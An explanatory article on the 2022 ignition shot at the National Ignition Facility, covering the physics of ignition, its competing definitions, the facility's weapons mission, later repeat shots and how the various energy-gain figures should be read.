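# The 2022 ignition result at the National Ignition Facility and how to read fusion milestones

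## What is fusion ignition, and what was the National Ignition Facility built for?

The National Ignition Facility (NIF) is the world's most energetic laser, located at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a nuclear weapons laboratory in California. It fires 192 beams at a target about a centimetre tall. Inside the target, a peppercorn-sized capsule of hydrogen fuel collapses so violently that some of the hydrogen fuses into helium. On 5 December 2022, one shot released 3.15 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from a target that had received 2.05 MJ of laser light, according to Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility surpasses long-awaited fusion milestone* (2022). It was the first controlled fusion experiment to release more energy than its target received.

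Officials and physicists called the result "ignition", a word with more than one meaning in fusion research. The facility also has a purpose that isn't clear from its name. Both facts affect how relevant the result is to power stations.

### Deuterium, tritium and the Lawson criterion

Fusion joins light nuclei into a heavier one. Ordinary hydrogen, the Sun's fuel, reacts too slowly to be useful on Earth, so researchers work mostly with two heavier forms, deuterium and tritium. When a deuterium nucleus and a tritium nucleus collide hard enough, they form a helium nucleus and a neutron. These weigh slightly less than the original two nuclei, and the difference in mass is released as 17.6 million electronvolts (MeV) of energy. The neutron carries 14.1 MeV and the helium nucleus 3.5 MeV.

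That 80/20 split matters because the neutron, which has no electric charge, mostly flies straight out of the fuel, while the charged helium nucleus collides with the electrons around it and gives up its energy as heat. Hotter fuel then fuses faster. *Energy Principles of Scientific Breakeven in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Hurricane, Callahan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reaction rate as roughly proportional to the 3.6th power of temperature near the bottom of the useful range, so fuel 10% hotter reacts about 40% faster. More reactions make more helium, which heats the fuel further.

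The fuel also loses heat, mainly by radiating X-rays and by conduction into colder surroundings. Below about 50 million degrees (4.3 kiloelectronvolts, or keV, the unit plasma physicists use for temperature), a deuterium-tritium plasma radiates energy faster than the helium from fusion can replace it. Squeezing the plasma does not lower this threshold, because heating and radiation both grow as the square of the density.

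The British engineer J. D. Lawson worked out that limit in 1955, in a report that stayed secret until 1957. He also saw that temperature is only half the requirement. The Lawson criterion, in its usual modern form, is that the fuel must be hot enough, and the product of its density and the time it holds together must be large enough, for the charged fusion products to heat it faster than it loses heat. Wurzel and Hsu (2021), in *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, derive a simple version for laser fusion. Fuel with $n$ nuclei per unit volume at temperature $T$ holds thermal energy $3nT$. If the helium is to deliver that much again in the time $\tau$ before the fuel flies apart, then

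$$n\tau = \frac{12\,T}{\langle\sigma v\rangle\,\varepsilon_\alpha}$$

where $\langle\sigma v\rangle$ measures how readily the nuclei react at that temperature and $\varepsilon_\alpha$ is the helium nucleus's 3.5 MeV. The real threshold at NIF is about three times higher. By the moment of peak burn only about half the helium energy has arrived, and that half must already exceed the heat content of the burning region by some 40%, as Wurzel and Hsu (2025) explain in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. They also warn that density and time can stand in for each other but that neither can make up for a low temperature.

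Denser fuel needs to be confined for less time, so fusion can be done in two quite different ways. Magnetic confinement holds a thin plasma for a long time with magnetic fields, usually in a doughnut-shaped vessel called a tokamak. Inertial confinement fusion compresses a fuel pellet so fast that its own inertia holds it together while it burns, for about a tenth of a billionth of a second at NIF. Livermore's director, Kim Budil, called the laser version "hot and fast" and the magnetic one "low and slow" at a public talk in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Science Fair Series* (2026). As of April 2026, magnetic machines had not ignited, according to the review *Quantum effects in plasmas* (2026).

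### From laser light to burning fuel

NIF's laser beams pass through holes in the two ends of a hohlraum, a small metal cylinder (gold-lined uranium in the December 2022 shot), and strike its inner wall rather than the fuel. The wall heats up and fills the cylinder with X-rays at about 3.5 million degrees, which press on the fuel capsule inside. Physicists call this indirect drive. Hurricane and colleagues estimate that only 10 to 15% of the laser energy reaches the capsule, because about half stays in the hohlraum wall and another third leaks back out through the holes. But X-rays make it easier to press on the capsule evenly from all sides than separate beams would.

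The capsule is a diamond shell two millimetres across. A layer of frozen deuterium and tritium, weighing about a fifth of a milligram, coats the inside, and a little deuterium-tritium vapour fills the middle. *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb and colleagues, 2024) describes how the capsule implodes. The X-rays boil off the outside of the diamond, and the escaping material drives the rest of the shell inward, much as exhaust drives a rocket. The pressure on the shell is about 150 million atmospheres. The shell reaches nearly 400 kilometres per second, then stops as it converges, and its energy of motion turns into heat and pressure. By then it has squeezed the frozen fuel to between 1,000 and 2,000 times its starting density and heated the vapour in the centre to 4–6 keV.

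That centre is the "hot spot". Only about a tenth of the fuel needs to get hot at this stage, which saves a lot of energy. The rest surrounds the hot spot in a cold, very dense layer. If the hot spot ignites, its temperature climbs well past 10 keV. Heat and helium nuclei spread into the cold layer, that fuel starts to burn too, and the burn travels outward. The fuel then explodes and becomes too thin to keep burning. Designers cannot avoid this, so even a very efficient capsule would burn only some tens of percent of its fuel.

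Small flaws in the implosion make ignition harder. A lopsided implosion leaves some of the shell's energy as useless motion, and specks of diamond that mix into the hot spot make it radiate more, so it must be compressed harder to ignite. John Nuckolls, the Livermore physicist who worked out the idea in the 1960s, expected about 1,000 joules of laser energy to be enough, but NIF needed two million. Budil attributes his low estimate to working with a pencil and a one-dimensional model, which made the problem look much simpler than it is.

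### Two meanings of ignition

In the older definition, which comes from Lawson, fuel ignites when fusion heats it faster than it loses heat. Runaway heating follows until the fuel blows apart. This definition is about power, the rates of heating and cooling inside a speck of plasma. Nobody can probe the plasma directly, so physicists infer these rates from the neutrons and X-rays that come out.

A second meaning of ignition dates from 1997, when a committee of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the plans for NIF. The National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Energy's Inertial Confinement Fusion Program* (1997) noted that laser-fusion researchers did not agree on a definition, and adopted a working one under which a shot ignites if it releases more fusion energy than the laser delivers to the target. The total fusion energy from a shot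 is its yield, and yield divided by laser energy is the target gain, so this definition requires a target gain above 1. A gain of exactly 1 is called scientific breakeven.

The committee had a decent reason for using a ratio of energies as a stand-in for a physical process. Livermore predicted that yield would stay near zero as laser energy increased, then rise steeply over a narrow range of energies to a gain of about 6. With so steep a rise, the exact threshold hardly matters, and a gain of 1 is easy to measure and hard to dispute. According to the Livermore physicist Omar Hurricane, the Department of Energy adopted the definition. He complained in a lecture, *How ignition and target gain > 1 was achieved in inertial fusion* (2023), that people often conflate terms that mean physically different things.

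A better reason why the two meanings nearly coincide is that very little of the laser's energy reaches the hot spot. In the December 2022 shot, about 19 kilojoules reached the fuel, by Hurricane and colleagues' accounting, and about two thirds of that, or roughly 0.6% of the laser energy, went into the hot spot. For such a shot to break even, fusion has to release about 160 times the energy that the implosion put into the hot spot. Helium nuclei carry a fifth of that yield, which is some 30 times the hot spot's original energy. A National Academies panel did a similar calculation for a smaller pulse in its *Interim Report* (2012) and got about 20 times. Fuel with that much self-heating has ignited by any reasonable definition, and Wurzel and Hsu conclude that ignition is "effectively required" for breakeven in laser fusion.

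The same reasoning does not hold for a tokamak. About 90% of a tokamak's heating power gets into the plasma, so at breakeven the helium supplies only around a fifth as much heat as the machine's heaters. A magnetic machine could pass breakeven while still far from ignition, and a power plant of that type might never need to ignite.

Even for laser fusion, meeting the Lawson criterion is not quite the same as meeting the 1997 definition of ignition, and for sixteen months NIF had done only the first. A shot on 8 August 2021 reached a target gain of 0.72. In *Lawson Criterion for Ignition Exceeded in an Inertial Fusion Experiment*, Abu-Shawareb, Acree, Adams and colleagues (2022) tested it against nine published versions of the Lawson criterion. It passed all nine but failed the 1997 definition. The nine are not equally demanding, since earlier and much weaker shots had also passed one of them,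 and some ignore the energy that the hot spot loses as it expands. But most of them clearly separated the August shot from all earlier ones. The 1997 review committee also expected the burn to start spreading into the cold fuel at a gain of about 0.3, below the gain its definition required.

*Cloud and Microjet Mix* (2022), a technical paper on what was limiting NIF's yields, disputes this. It argues that the Academies' definition describes breakeven and should never have been called ignition, and that the August 2021 shot did not ignite in the proper sense either. The first objection seems right. The nine tests are fairly strong evidence against the second, though they all depend on inferred conditions inside the hot spot. The December 2022 shot had a target gain of about 1.5 and also passed the Lawson test that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues applied to it, so it counts as ignition under either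 definition.

### A laser for the weapons programme

The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the country's nuclear warheads, pays for NIF. The United States carried out its last explosive nuclear test in 1992 and signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1996, but it kept its warheads and needed to judge whether they would still work as they aged. The programme for doing this without explosive tests, called stockpile stewardship, relies on computer models and laboratory experiments. Most modern warheads get part of their energy from fusion, and an igniting capsule brings a tiny amount of matter closer to the conditions in an exploding warhead than other laboratory experiments can. Weapons scientists use the shots to check their models and can also expose materials to the burst of neutrons.

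The 1997 committee named stewardship as NIF's main mission. In the *Executive Summary* of its National Academies review, it argued that a hard and exciting problem would draw good scientists into weapons work, and that predicting the outcome of a NIF shot would test their judgement as underground explosions once had. Victor Reis, who ran the Energy Department's defence programmes in the 1990s, gave Physics Today another reason for building NIF. He recalled that people were saying the country no longer needed Livermore after the Cold War, and said NIF was the big science project that would keep the laboratory going.

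Energy research came second from the start. The committee thought ignition at NIF would help engineers work out what a fusion power plant needs, but it also wrote that this type of laser was too inefficient to drive one. The designers wanted the best chance of igniting a capsule at all. The budget reflects the same priorities. In 2022 the weapons agency was spending $580 million a year on inertial fusion, while the Energy Department requested $3 million for inertial fusion as an energy source, as Thomas (2022) reported in *National Ignition Facility Achieves Long-Sought Fusion Goal*.

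Construction began in May 1997, with a planned cost of $1.148 billion and completion due in September 2003. The Energy Department announced completion on 31 March 2009, and one of its budget officials told the Arms Control Association that the project had cost $3.5 billion (*National Ignition Facility Completed*, 2009). The two figures may not cover exactly the same expenses, since the 1997 estimate left out $397 million of related operating money. Even with that money added to the estimate, the final cost was more than twice the planned amount.

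The committee had believed that Livermore could build the laser for the stated price, and had called ignition "likely, but not guaranteed". It was badly wrong about the price. NIF did eventually achieve ignition, but it missed its first target date, in 2012, and by 2016 the weapons agency publicly doubted that it ever would.

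## What happened in the December 2022 shot, and has it been repeated?

For its first decade, NIF was far from ignition. Its best yields rose from 2.5 kilojoules in the first campaign to 25, then 55, then 170 kilojoules by early 2021, according to slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Even 170 kilojoules was less than a tenth of the laser energy. On 8 August 2021, a shot released 1.3 megajoules, about eight times the yield of a shot six months earlier, with slightly less laser energy.

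The December 2022 experiment grew out of attempts to understand that jump and to repeat it, which took the team sixteen months.

### Why the August 2021 shot was hard to repeat

The 2024 paper by Abu-Shawareb and colleagues lists the small changes behind the jump. The team shrank the tube that feeds fuel into the capsule from 5 to 2 micrometres across, because the tube was causing capsule material to squirt into the hot spot. They used capsules with fewer pits and voids. They also narrowed the holes that let the laser into the hohlraum, so that fewer X-rays leaked out, and used the saved energy to lengthen the laser pulse.

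Small changes could have such a large effect because the fuel's self-heating magnifies any difference in the hot spot's starting temperature. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025) calls this a threshold effect. Far below the threshold, a flaw in the capsule reduces the yield somewhat, but close to the threshold, the same flaw can prevent the runaway heating from starting.

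After the August 2021 shot, the team fired five more with nearly the same target and laser pulse. All five yielded less energy than the August shot, by factors of about 2 to 5, which would put their yields roughly between 0.3 and 0.7 MJ. The team traced the shortfalls to two causes.

One was asymmetry, which arises when the X-rays push harder on one side of the capsule or the wall is thinner there. It could cut the yield roughly in half even though the remaining errors were already tiny. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *3.15MJ Briefing* (2023), the laser is accurate to within 50 micrometres in aim, 30 trillionths of a second in timing and a few per cent in power. The capsule walls in the August 2021 and December 2022 shots varied in thickness by less than 0.2 micrometres.

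Mixing did more damage, up to a factor of about 5. Pits, specks of debris and the fill tube leave small bumps in the imploding shell. The bumps grow as the shell accelerates and eventually push capsule material into the fuel.

After five failures, it was reasonable to wonder whether the August 2021 result had been a fluke. In one sense it probably was, since the design seems to have needed an unusually good capsule and an unusually good laser pulse on the same day. But if the later shots failed because the design was so close to the threshold, the designers could move it further past the threshold so that it would tolerate ordinary flaws.

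### A longer pulse and a thicker capsule

Guided by simulations, the team thickened the capsule's diamond wall by about 6 micrometres, or about 7%, and raised the laser energy by about 8%, from 1.89 to 2.05 MJ. A thicker shell has more mass, so it holds the burning fuel together for longer. It is also less sensitive to asymmetry and mixing, but it takes more energy to push inward. The team expected the areal density at peak compression (the mass per unit area along a line from the centre outward) to rise by 15 to 20%.

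Getting 8% more energy out of the laser took more than six years of work, most of it on protecting the glass optics from damage. During a shot, debris from the target and the outermost shields scars the more valuable optics behind them. Engineers added an extra silica shield to 128 of the 192 beams and put metal barriers in front of some of the lower ones. They also spent three years modernising the 20-year-old system that shapes the pulse before the amplifiers boost it, finishing in 2022 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2024). They still kept the peak power at 440 terawatts for fear of damage, so the extra energy had to come from a longer pulse.

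A longer pulse makes it harder to keep the implosion round. The laser boils the hohlraum wall where it strikes, and a longer pulse gives the resulting plasma more time to spread inward and block the beams aimed at the middle of the cylinder. The capsule then gets too little push around its waist and implodes into a flattened shape. To correct this, the team set the inner and outer beams to slightly different wavelengths. Beams that cross in a plasma can exchange energy, and the wavelength difference controls how much energy passes and in which direction.

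The first test of the new design, in September 2022, yielded 1.2 MJ, slightly less than the August 2021 shot despite the thicker capsule and stronger laser. The team had limited the wavelength difference for safety, and the hot spot was flattened. After the designers adjusted their simulations to match this result, the simulations predicted that a round implosion would yield at least 2.5 times as much. A machine-learning model trained on earlier shots also predicted a significant chance of breakeven on the next attempt.

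For that attempt the team retuned the laser's wavelengths and pulse shape but kept its energy the same. The laser fired at 1:03 a.m. on 5 December. (NIF labels a shot by the day its countdown begins, so this one is N221204.) Alex Zylstra, one of the physicists on duty, woke his colleague Dave Schlossberg with a phone call. "I think something interesting happened," he said, as de la Garza (2024) reported in *Inside the Nuclear Fusion Facility That Changed the World*. The shot yielded 3.1 MJ, about 2.6 times as much as the September shot.

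| | August 2021 | September 2022 | December 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot label | N210808 | N220919 | N221204 |
| Laser energy (MJ) | 1.89 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
| Peak laser power (terawatts) | 441 | 440 | 440 |
| Yield (MJ) | 1.3 ± 0.07 | 1.2 ± 0.06 | 3.1 ± 0.16 |
| Target gain | 0.72 | 0.57 | 1.5 |
| Share of fuel burned | 1.8% | 1.6% | 4.3% |
| Fuel temperature during the burn (keV) | 10.9 | 10.1 | 13.1 |
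| Energy in the hot spot (kilojoules) | 54 | 53 | 118 |

The September and December shots are the most informative to compare because they used the same design at the same laser energy and power. Most of the difference in their results probably comes from the shape of the implosion, though two shots are too few to rule out a contribution from the capsules. More laser energy made the December result possible but was not enough by itself.

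Kritcher (2023), the lead designer of the shot, reported in her talk *Achieving target gain 1.5 in fusion experiments at the NIF* that the fuel reached more than twice the pressure and more than five times the temperature of the Sun's centre. Yet over 95% of the fuel did not burn.

A fairly simple formula explains most of the improvement on August 2021. When only a small share $\Phi$ of the fuel burns, the shares in two shots should compare roughly as

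$$\frac{\Phi_1}{\Phi_2} \approx \frac{(\rho R)_1}{(\rho R)_2}\left(\frac{T_1}{T_2}\right)^{m-0.5}$$

where $\rho R$ is the areal density and $T$ the temperature. The exponent $m$, about 2.3 here, describes how steeply the reaction rate climbs with temperature. The 0.5 comes off because hotter fuel flies apart sooner. The December fuel had about 15% more areal density and was about 35% hotter by the measure that Abu-Shawareb and colleagues preferred for this comparison, so the formula predicts that about twice as large a share should burn, give or take an eighth. The measured ratio was between 2.3 and 2.4. The agreement makes it less likely that the extra yield came from something the designers did not understand.

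The December shot reached ignition with an imperfect capsule. The capsule's surface had 70 pits, compared with 269 on the August 2021 capsule, but its wall contained more than 400 specks of a tungsten compound, compared with 15 in the earlier one. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, the team knew about the specks before the shot and suspected they would hurt the result.

### How the team measured the yield

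The NIF team works out the fusion energy of a shot by counting neutrons, because nobody can collect that energy and compare it directly with the energy of the laser pulse. Each fusion reaction makes one neutron and releases 17.6 MeV, so the number of neutrons gives the energy.

Two kinds of instrument counted the neutrons from the shot. One was a magnetic recoil spectrometer, in which neutrons knock charged particles out of a thin foil and a magnet sorts those particles by energy. The other was a set of three zirconium foils, which become radioactive when fast neutrons hit them, so their radioactivity afterwards shows how many neutrons arrived. Physicists had calibrated both in absolute terms, so neither depended on an assumed yield from an earlier shot.

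Both instruments count neutrons that leave the target at close to full energy. Some neutrons collide with the dense fuel on the way out and slow down, so the team corrects for them using the ratio of neutrons between 10 and 12 MeV to those between 13 and 15 MeV. In December this ratio was 2.83%, so the team multiplied the full-energy count by $e^{4 \times 0.0283}$, or about 1.12. The corrected total was $1.12 \times 10^{18}$ neutrons, with an uncertainty of about 5%. Multiplying by 17.6 MeV gives 3.16 MJ, close to the 3.15 MJ the laboratory announced and the 3.1 MJ in the paper.

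A third method used X-rays. The burning fuel reheats the hohlraum, which then glows more brightly, and the extra brightness also indicated a yield of 3.1 MJ. The physicists had calibrated this method against the yields of earlier shots, so it is a useful but not fully independent check on the neutron counts.

The team also lowered its reported laser energies by a few per cent, because neutrons from high-yield shots disturb the instruments that measure the laser's energy. This correction slightly raises the gain, but it does not change the conclusion that the yield exceeded the laser energy. The difference was more than six times the stated error, and an error of a few per cent in 2.05 MJ would barely narrow it.

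### The ignition shots since then

The first repeat came almost eight months later, on 30 July 2023, when the team fired the same design with a cleaner capsule and got 3.88 MJ from the same 2.05 MJ of laser energy. Physics Today's *National Ignition Facility earns its name for a second time* (2023) gave the uncertainty as 0.31 MJ. The increase over December is about twice the combined error, so the better capsule probably helped. Another repeat in early September 2023 reached a target gain of only about 1. Three nearly identical shots had therefore produced gains of 1.5, 1.9 and about 1. The new design was clearly better than that of August 2021, whose near-copies had all failed, but its yield could still vary by almost a factor of two.

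Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory had counted eight shots with a target gain above 1 by late May 2025. *Igniting the future*, an overview from IFPiLM, Poland's institute for plasma physics and laser fusion, lists the energies for the seven after the first. Two more shots in 2025 bring the total to ten. The gains below come from dividing the rounded energies.

| Date | Laser energy (MJ) | Yield (MJ) | Target gain |
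|---|---|---|---|
| 5 December 2022 | 2.05 | 3.15 | 1.5 |
| 30 July 2023 | 2.05 | 3.88 | 1.9 |
| 8 October 2023 | 1.9 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 30 October 2023 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 1.5 |
| 10 February 2024 | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| 18 November 2024 | 2.2 | 4.1 | 1.9 |
| 23 February 2025 | 2.05 | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| 7 April 2025 | 2.08 | 8.6 | 4.1 |
| June 2025 | – | 2.4 | above 1 |
| 1 October 2025 | 2.065 | 3.6 | 1.7 |

The laboratory did not count the September 2023 shot, presumably because its gain did not clearly exceed 1. *Lighting a Star on Earth* (2025), an American Physical Society press release for a physics conference, put the number of repeats at ten, which seems to include the original shot. It also described NIF as consistently reaching gains above 2, but only three of the ten shots did.

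More laser energy is expected to make results less erratic. NIF was originally designed for 1.8 MJ, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) described the increase to 2.2 MJ as crucial because a target's performance depends so strongly on the energy it receives. All three shots at 2.2 MJ ignited, which fits that expectation. The record yield, however, came from a shot with about 5% less laser energy and a better capsule.

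The team improved the capsule by changing how its tungsten was distributed. Manufacturers add a little tungsten to the diamond shell to stop penetrating X-rays from heating the fuel too early. They used to put it in a buried layer with sharp edges, and simulations suggested that these edges were causing much of the mixing. In the new capsules, the tungsten concentration rises and falls smoothly over about 6 micrometres. The team also tried to spread the tungsten more evenly around the shell, because shells rattle in a pan during coating and can pick up more tungsten in some places than others.

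The February 2025 shot, which used a capsule of the new type, yielded 5.0 MJ, about 30% more than the July 2023 repeat at the same laser energy. That comparison alone is weak evidence, because yields can vary so much between shots of the same design. In April the team tested the design again and got 8.6 MJ. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026) attributes the further rise to a higher-quality target and better laser delivery. Both shots yielded well above the older ones at about the same laser energy, and simulations explain why, so the case for the new capsules is fairly good. Brunton (2026), who directs NIF, reported in *National Ignition Facility Update* that most ignition campaigns now favour them, but was cautious about the reason, saying only that they appear to tolerate mixing better. A paper on the method appeared in *Physical Review Letters* in October 2026, according to Fusion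 Energy Base's publication list.

The two most recent shots in the table used ignition as a tool for other experiments rather than to seek a record. The laboratory could hardly have planned on using ignition this way in 2022. In June 2025 a team led by Los Alamos, another US weapons laboratory, cut windows into the hohlraum so that X-rays from the burning fuel could reach material samples outside. The windows could have spoiled the implosion, but the shot still released 2.4 ± 0.09 MJ (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). On 1 October 2025 Livermore exposed samples of weapons-grade plutonium to the neutrons from a 3.6 MJ shot, to test whether warheads could survive an encounter with missile defences. The laser delivered 2.065 MJ, according to the defence association AFCEA.

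NIF's failure rate is harder to establish because the laboratory publishes its successes but no matching total of attempts. Dividing ten by the number of all NIF shots would be misleading, because most of them never aim at ignition. Some only check the timing of shock waves or the roundness of an implosion, and others have nothing to do with fusion. Since the 2.05 MJ design first fired in September 2022, there have been at least two misses, the first test and the September 2023 repeat. Based on the published record, the success rate is therefore ten in twelve at best. The true rate is probably lower, since failures attract fewer announcements. *NIF and JLF User Groups Celebrate Milestones and New Capabilities* (Evangelista, 2026) reports that Vincent Tang, who heads the laboratory's laser programme, told NIF's users in February 2026 that the team was getting into a groove but that ignition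 shots "are never going to be easy".

As of early December 2026, the plutonium experiment appears to be the latest ignition shot on the public record, though there may have been unreported ones. News of the 8.6 MJ shot first came from an anonymous source who spoke to TechCrunch, and the laboratory confirmed it afterwards, according to heise online's *National Ignition Facility reports new energy record in nuclear fusion*. Ignition shots might also have become rarer.

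### Optics damage and the planned upgrade

By February 2026, NIF's managers had temporarily cut the maximum laser energy from 2.2 to 1.9 MJ because debris was damaging the final optics, the last pieces of glass that the beams pass through before the target. The laboratory's annual report calls the cut a precaution, but Brunton wrote in his presentation to users that money for refurbishment had come too late and that the risk of excessive damage had become real.

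Ignition is difficult but possible at 1.9 MJ. The October 2023 shot achieved it at that energy, with a gain of about 1.3, and the August 2021 shot came close. However, a 1.9 MJ limit leaves much less margin for a poor capsule and rules out the 2.05 MJ pulses that produced the best results.

The damage is worst in 32 of the 192 beamlines. Each beamline ends in a one-ton module of optics at the edge of the target chamber, and in February workers were halfway through refurbishing the modules on those 32. Brunton expected the laser to return to 2.05 MJ from the summer of 2026 and planned to decide during the following fiscal year whether to raise it to 2.2 MJ, depending on how much damage the optics were taking. The other 160 modules would follow over the next few years. If funded, the refurbishment of the whole facility should finish in 2031.

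Livermore also wants a stronger laser. Its Enhanced Yield Capability project would add laser glass to empty slots in the existing amplifiers and raise the maximum energy to 2.6 MJ. The Energy Department formally recognised the need for the project in September 2024. According to the weapons agency NNSA (2026), the project passed its next approval stage, which covers the conceptual design, in April 2026. Brunton said the upgraded laser would start operating in 2032, again if it is funded.

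The laboratory expects the upgrade to allow yields above 30 MJ, about three and a half times the record, with 25% more laser energy than the record shot used. AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026) quotes the Livermore physicist John Lindl as saying much the same, though he describes such yields as a possibility that also depends on better implosions. Yields could rise steeply because more energy can drive a heavier capsule that holds together for longer, but the fuel would have to burn far more completely. Judging by the December 2022 figures, burning all of that capsule's fuel would release about 73 MJ. The record shot burned roughly 12% of that amount of fuel, and 30 MJ would require about 40%, unless the new capsules hold more. No NIF shot has come near 40%, and the failed repeats of 2021 and the flattened implosion of September 2022 are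 good reasons to treat 30 MJ as a design goal until a shot reaches it.

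## How much energy went in, and in what sense was there a net gain?

A target gain of 1.5 means the December 2022 shot released about one and a half times as much energy as the laser light delivered to the target. But the laser used far more energy in electricity than it delivered as light, and only a small part of the light's energy reached the fuel. Dividing the fusion energy by these other amounts gives gains from about 0.01 to about 173. All of them are correct, so a claim of "net energy" is hard to interpret without knowing which energy input was counted.

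### Gains from the fuel outward

Every gain is a fraction, with the energy that comes out on top and the energy that goes in underneath. Wurzel and Hsu define a series of them, with boundaries that move outward from the fuel to the electricity grid. They write their formulas in terms of power, but energy is simpler for a single pulse. If $Y$ is the yield, then fuel gain, target gain (their "scientific gain") and wall-plug gain are

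$$Q_{\text{fuel}} = \frac{Y}{E_{\text{fuel}}} \qquad Q_{\text{sci}} = \frac{Y}{E_{\text{laser}}} \qquad Q_{\text{wp}} = \frac{Y}{E_{\text{electricity}}}$$

where $E_{\text{fuel}}$ is the energy that reaches the fuel, $E_{\text{laser}}$ is the laser light that reaches the target, and $E_{\text{electricity}}$ is the electricity that the experiment draws.

Indirect drive needs one more ratio, because the laser heats a hohlraum and only the X-rays from its wall reach the capsule. Capsule gain is

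$$G_{\text{capsule}} = \frac{Y}{E_{\text{capsule}}}$$

where $E_{\text{capsule}}$ is the X-ray energy that the capsule absorbs. In direct drive, where the beams hit the capsule itself, capsule gain and target gain are the same thing.

Abu-Shawareb and colleagues give the first three rows of this table. The last row assumes 300 MJ of electricity for every shot.

| Gain | Energy in the denominator | February 2021 | August 2021 | December 2022 |
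|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel gain | Energy that reached the fuel | 9.8 | 73 | 173 |
| Capsule gain | X-rays that the capsule absorbed | 0.75 | 5.8 | 12 |
| Target gain | Laser light | 0.09 | 0.7 | 1.5 |
| Wall-plug gain | Electricity | 0.0006 | 0.004 | 0.01 |

NIF has broken even several times, each by a different definition of gain. Its fuel gain reached 1 around 2013, when its target gain was 0.015. By February 2021 the fuel gain was nearly 10. Above a fuel gain of 5, the helium nuclei heat the fuel more than the implosion does, because they carry a fifth of the fusion energy. The capsule gain passed 1 in August 2021 and the target gain did so in December 2022, but the wall-plug gain has never been close to 1.

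Fuel gain is the least settled of these ratios, because researchers have to infer the energy in the fuel and define that energy differently. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues divide the fusion energy by the work that the implosion does on the fuel, while Wurzel and Hsu divide it by the shell's kinetic energy. Kritcher gave a fuel gain above 250 for the December shot, which fits her estimate of 10 to 15 kilojoules in the moving fuel better than the 18 kilojoules used to calculate the figure of 173. Physicists at the OMEGA laser in Rochester, New York, divided by the heat in the hot spot alone and reported a fuel gain above 1 from experiments with a target gain of 0.02, as Wurzel and Hsu noted in their 2025 update.

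### Where the energy goes

NIF stores the energy for a shot in 3,840 capacitors, which charge for about a minute and then discharge in 400 millionths of a second to light 7,680 flashlamps. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Power Conditioning*, the flashlamps receive nearly 330 MJ on each shot. The flashlamps energise slabs of glass, which amplify the laser pulse as it passes through.

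Most of the lamps' energy turns into heat, and only about 4 MJ leaves the amplifiers as infrared light. Crystals then convert the infrared to ultraviolet, losing about half of its energy. The loss is worthwhile because a plasma absorbs shorter wavelengths better, as Spaeth, Manes and colleagues (2014) explain in *Description of the NIF Laser*.

| Stage | Energy | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
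| Electricity to the flashlamps | about 330 MJ | – |
| Infrared laser light | about 4 MJ | about 1% |
| Ultraviolet light on the target | 2.05 MJ | about 50% |
| X-rays that the capsule absorbs | about 0.26 MJ | about 13% |
| Energy that reaches the fuel | about 0.018 MJ | about 7% |

The last two energies come from dividing the 3.1 MJ yield by the capsule gain and the fuel gain.

Nearly all of the ultraviolet light heats the hohlraum. In the December shot, about 48 kilojoules, or 2% of the total, scattered back towards the laser. The large losses come afterwards, first in the hohlraum and then in the capsule, where most of the absorbed energy goes into the material that boils off the surface.

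The laser turned about 1/160 of the electricity into ultraviolet light, and the target passed about 1/115 of that light's energy to the fuel. Fusion then released 173 times the energy that the fuel had received, or about 1.5 times (173/115) the energy of the laser light. This made up for the losses in the target, but was not nearly enough to make up for the losses in the laser as well.

### 300, 330 or 422 megajoules?

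Published figures for the electricity used for a shot differ by more than 100 MJ. At a technical panel on 13 December 2022, the Livermore physicist Mark Herrmann said the experiment had drawn about 300 MJ from the grid, according to a transcript from Rev (2022). Kritcher's slides list the "wall plug energy" as more than 300–400 MJ. A figure of 422 MJ also circulates.

The 422 MJ is almost certainly the most the capacitors can hold, rather than what a shot uses. *An Update on the Status of the NIF Power-Conditioning System* (Arnold, Hulsey and colleagues, 2008) describes 192 storage modules that each hold up to 2.2 MJ, or 422 MJ in total. The real capacity may be slightly lower, since *An Update on NIF Pulsed Power* (Arnold, James and colleagues, 2009) gives about 2 MJ per module, or 384 MJ in total.

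A shot does not need fully charged capacitors. *Main Amplifier Power Conditioning for the National Ignition Facility* (Newton and Wilson, 1998) describes an original design that needed only about 260 MJ at the lamps to produce 1.8 MJ of laser light. The laboratory's present figure of 330 MJ also counts energy at the lamps. Kritcher's range runs from roughly 330 MJ to nearly the capacitors' full capacity, so it probably reflects both energy delivered to the lamps and energy stored in the capacitors.

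Herrmann's figure for energy from the grid is harder to explain, because the grid must supply at least as much energy as reaches the lamps. He was probably rounding, unless the December shot used less than the usual 330 MJ. Abu-Shawareb and colleagues wrote that the facility typically consumes 100 times the laser energy. That would be only 205 MJ for this shot, so their figure looks like an order-of-magnitude estimate. None of these figures seems to include the electricity that keeps the building running between shots.

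The choice of input energy figure hardly matters, because the wall-plug gain of the December shot rounds to 0.01 with all three. It is 0.0105 with 300 MJ, 0.0095 with 330 MJ and 0.0075 with 422 MJ.

By the same calculation, the record 8.6 MJ shot of April 2025 had a wall-plug gain of about 0.03, if it too used 300 MJ of electricity. That is nearly three times the December 2022 value, because the yield rose while the laser energy stayed almost the same. The fusion yield was still only about 3% of the electricity used, even before any losses from converting heat to electricity.

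### What if NIF had a turbine?

A power station has to turn fusion heat into electricity and send some of it back to its driver. Engineering gain compares what is left for the grid with what the driver takes:

$$Q_{\text{eng}} = \frac{E_{\text{grid}}}{E_{\text{driver}}} = \eta_{\text{elec}}\,\eta_E\,(Q_{\text{sci}} + 1) - 1$$

Here $\eta_E$ is the share of the driver's electricity that reaches the target as laser light, and $\eta_{\text{elec}}$ is the share of the heat that the plant converts to electricity. The 1 inside the brackets accounts for the laser's energy, which also ends up as heat that a plant could collect. The 1 at the end subtracts the electricity that goes back to the driver.

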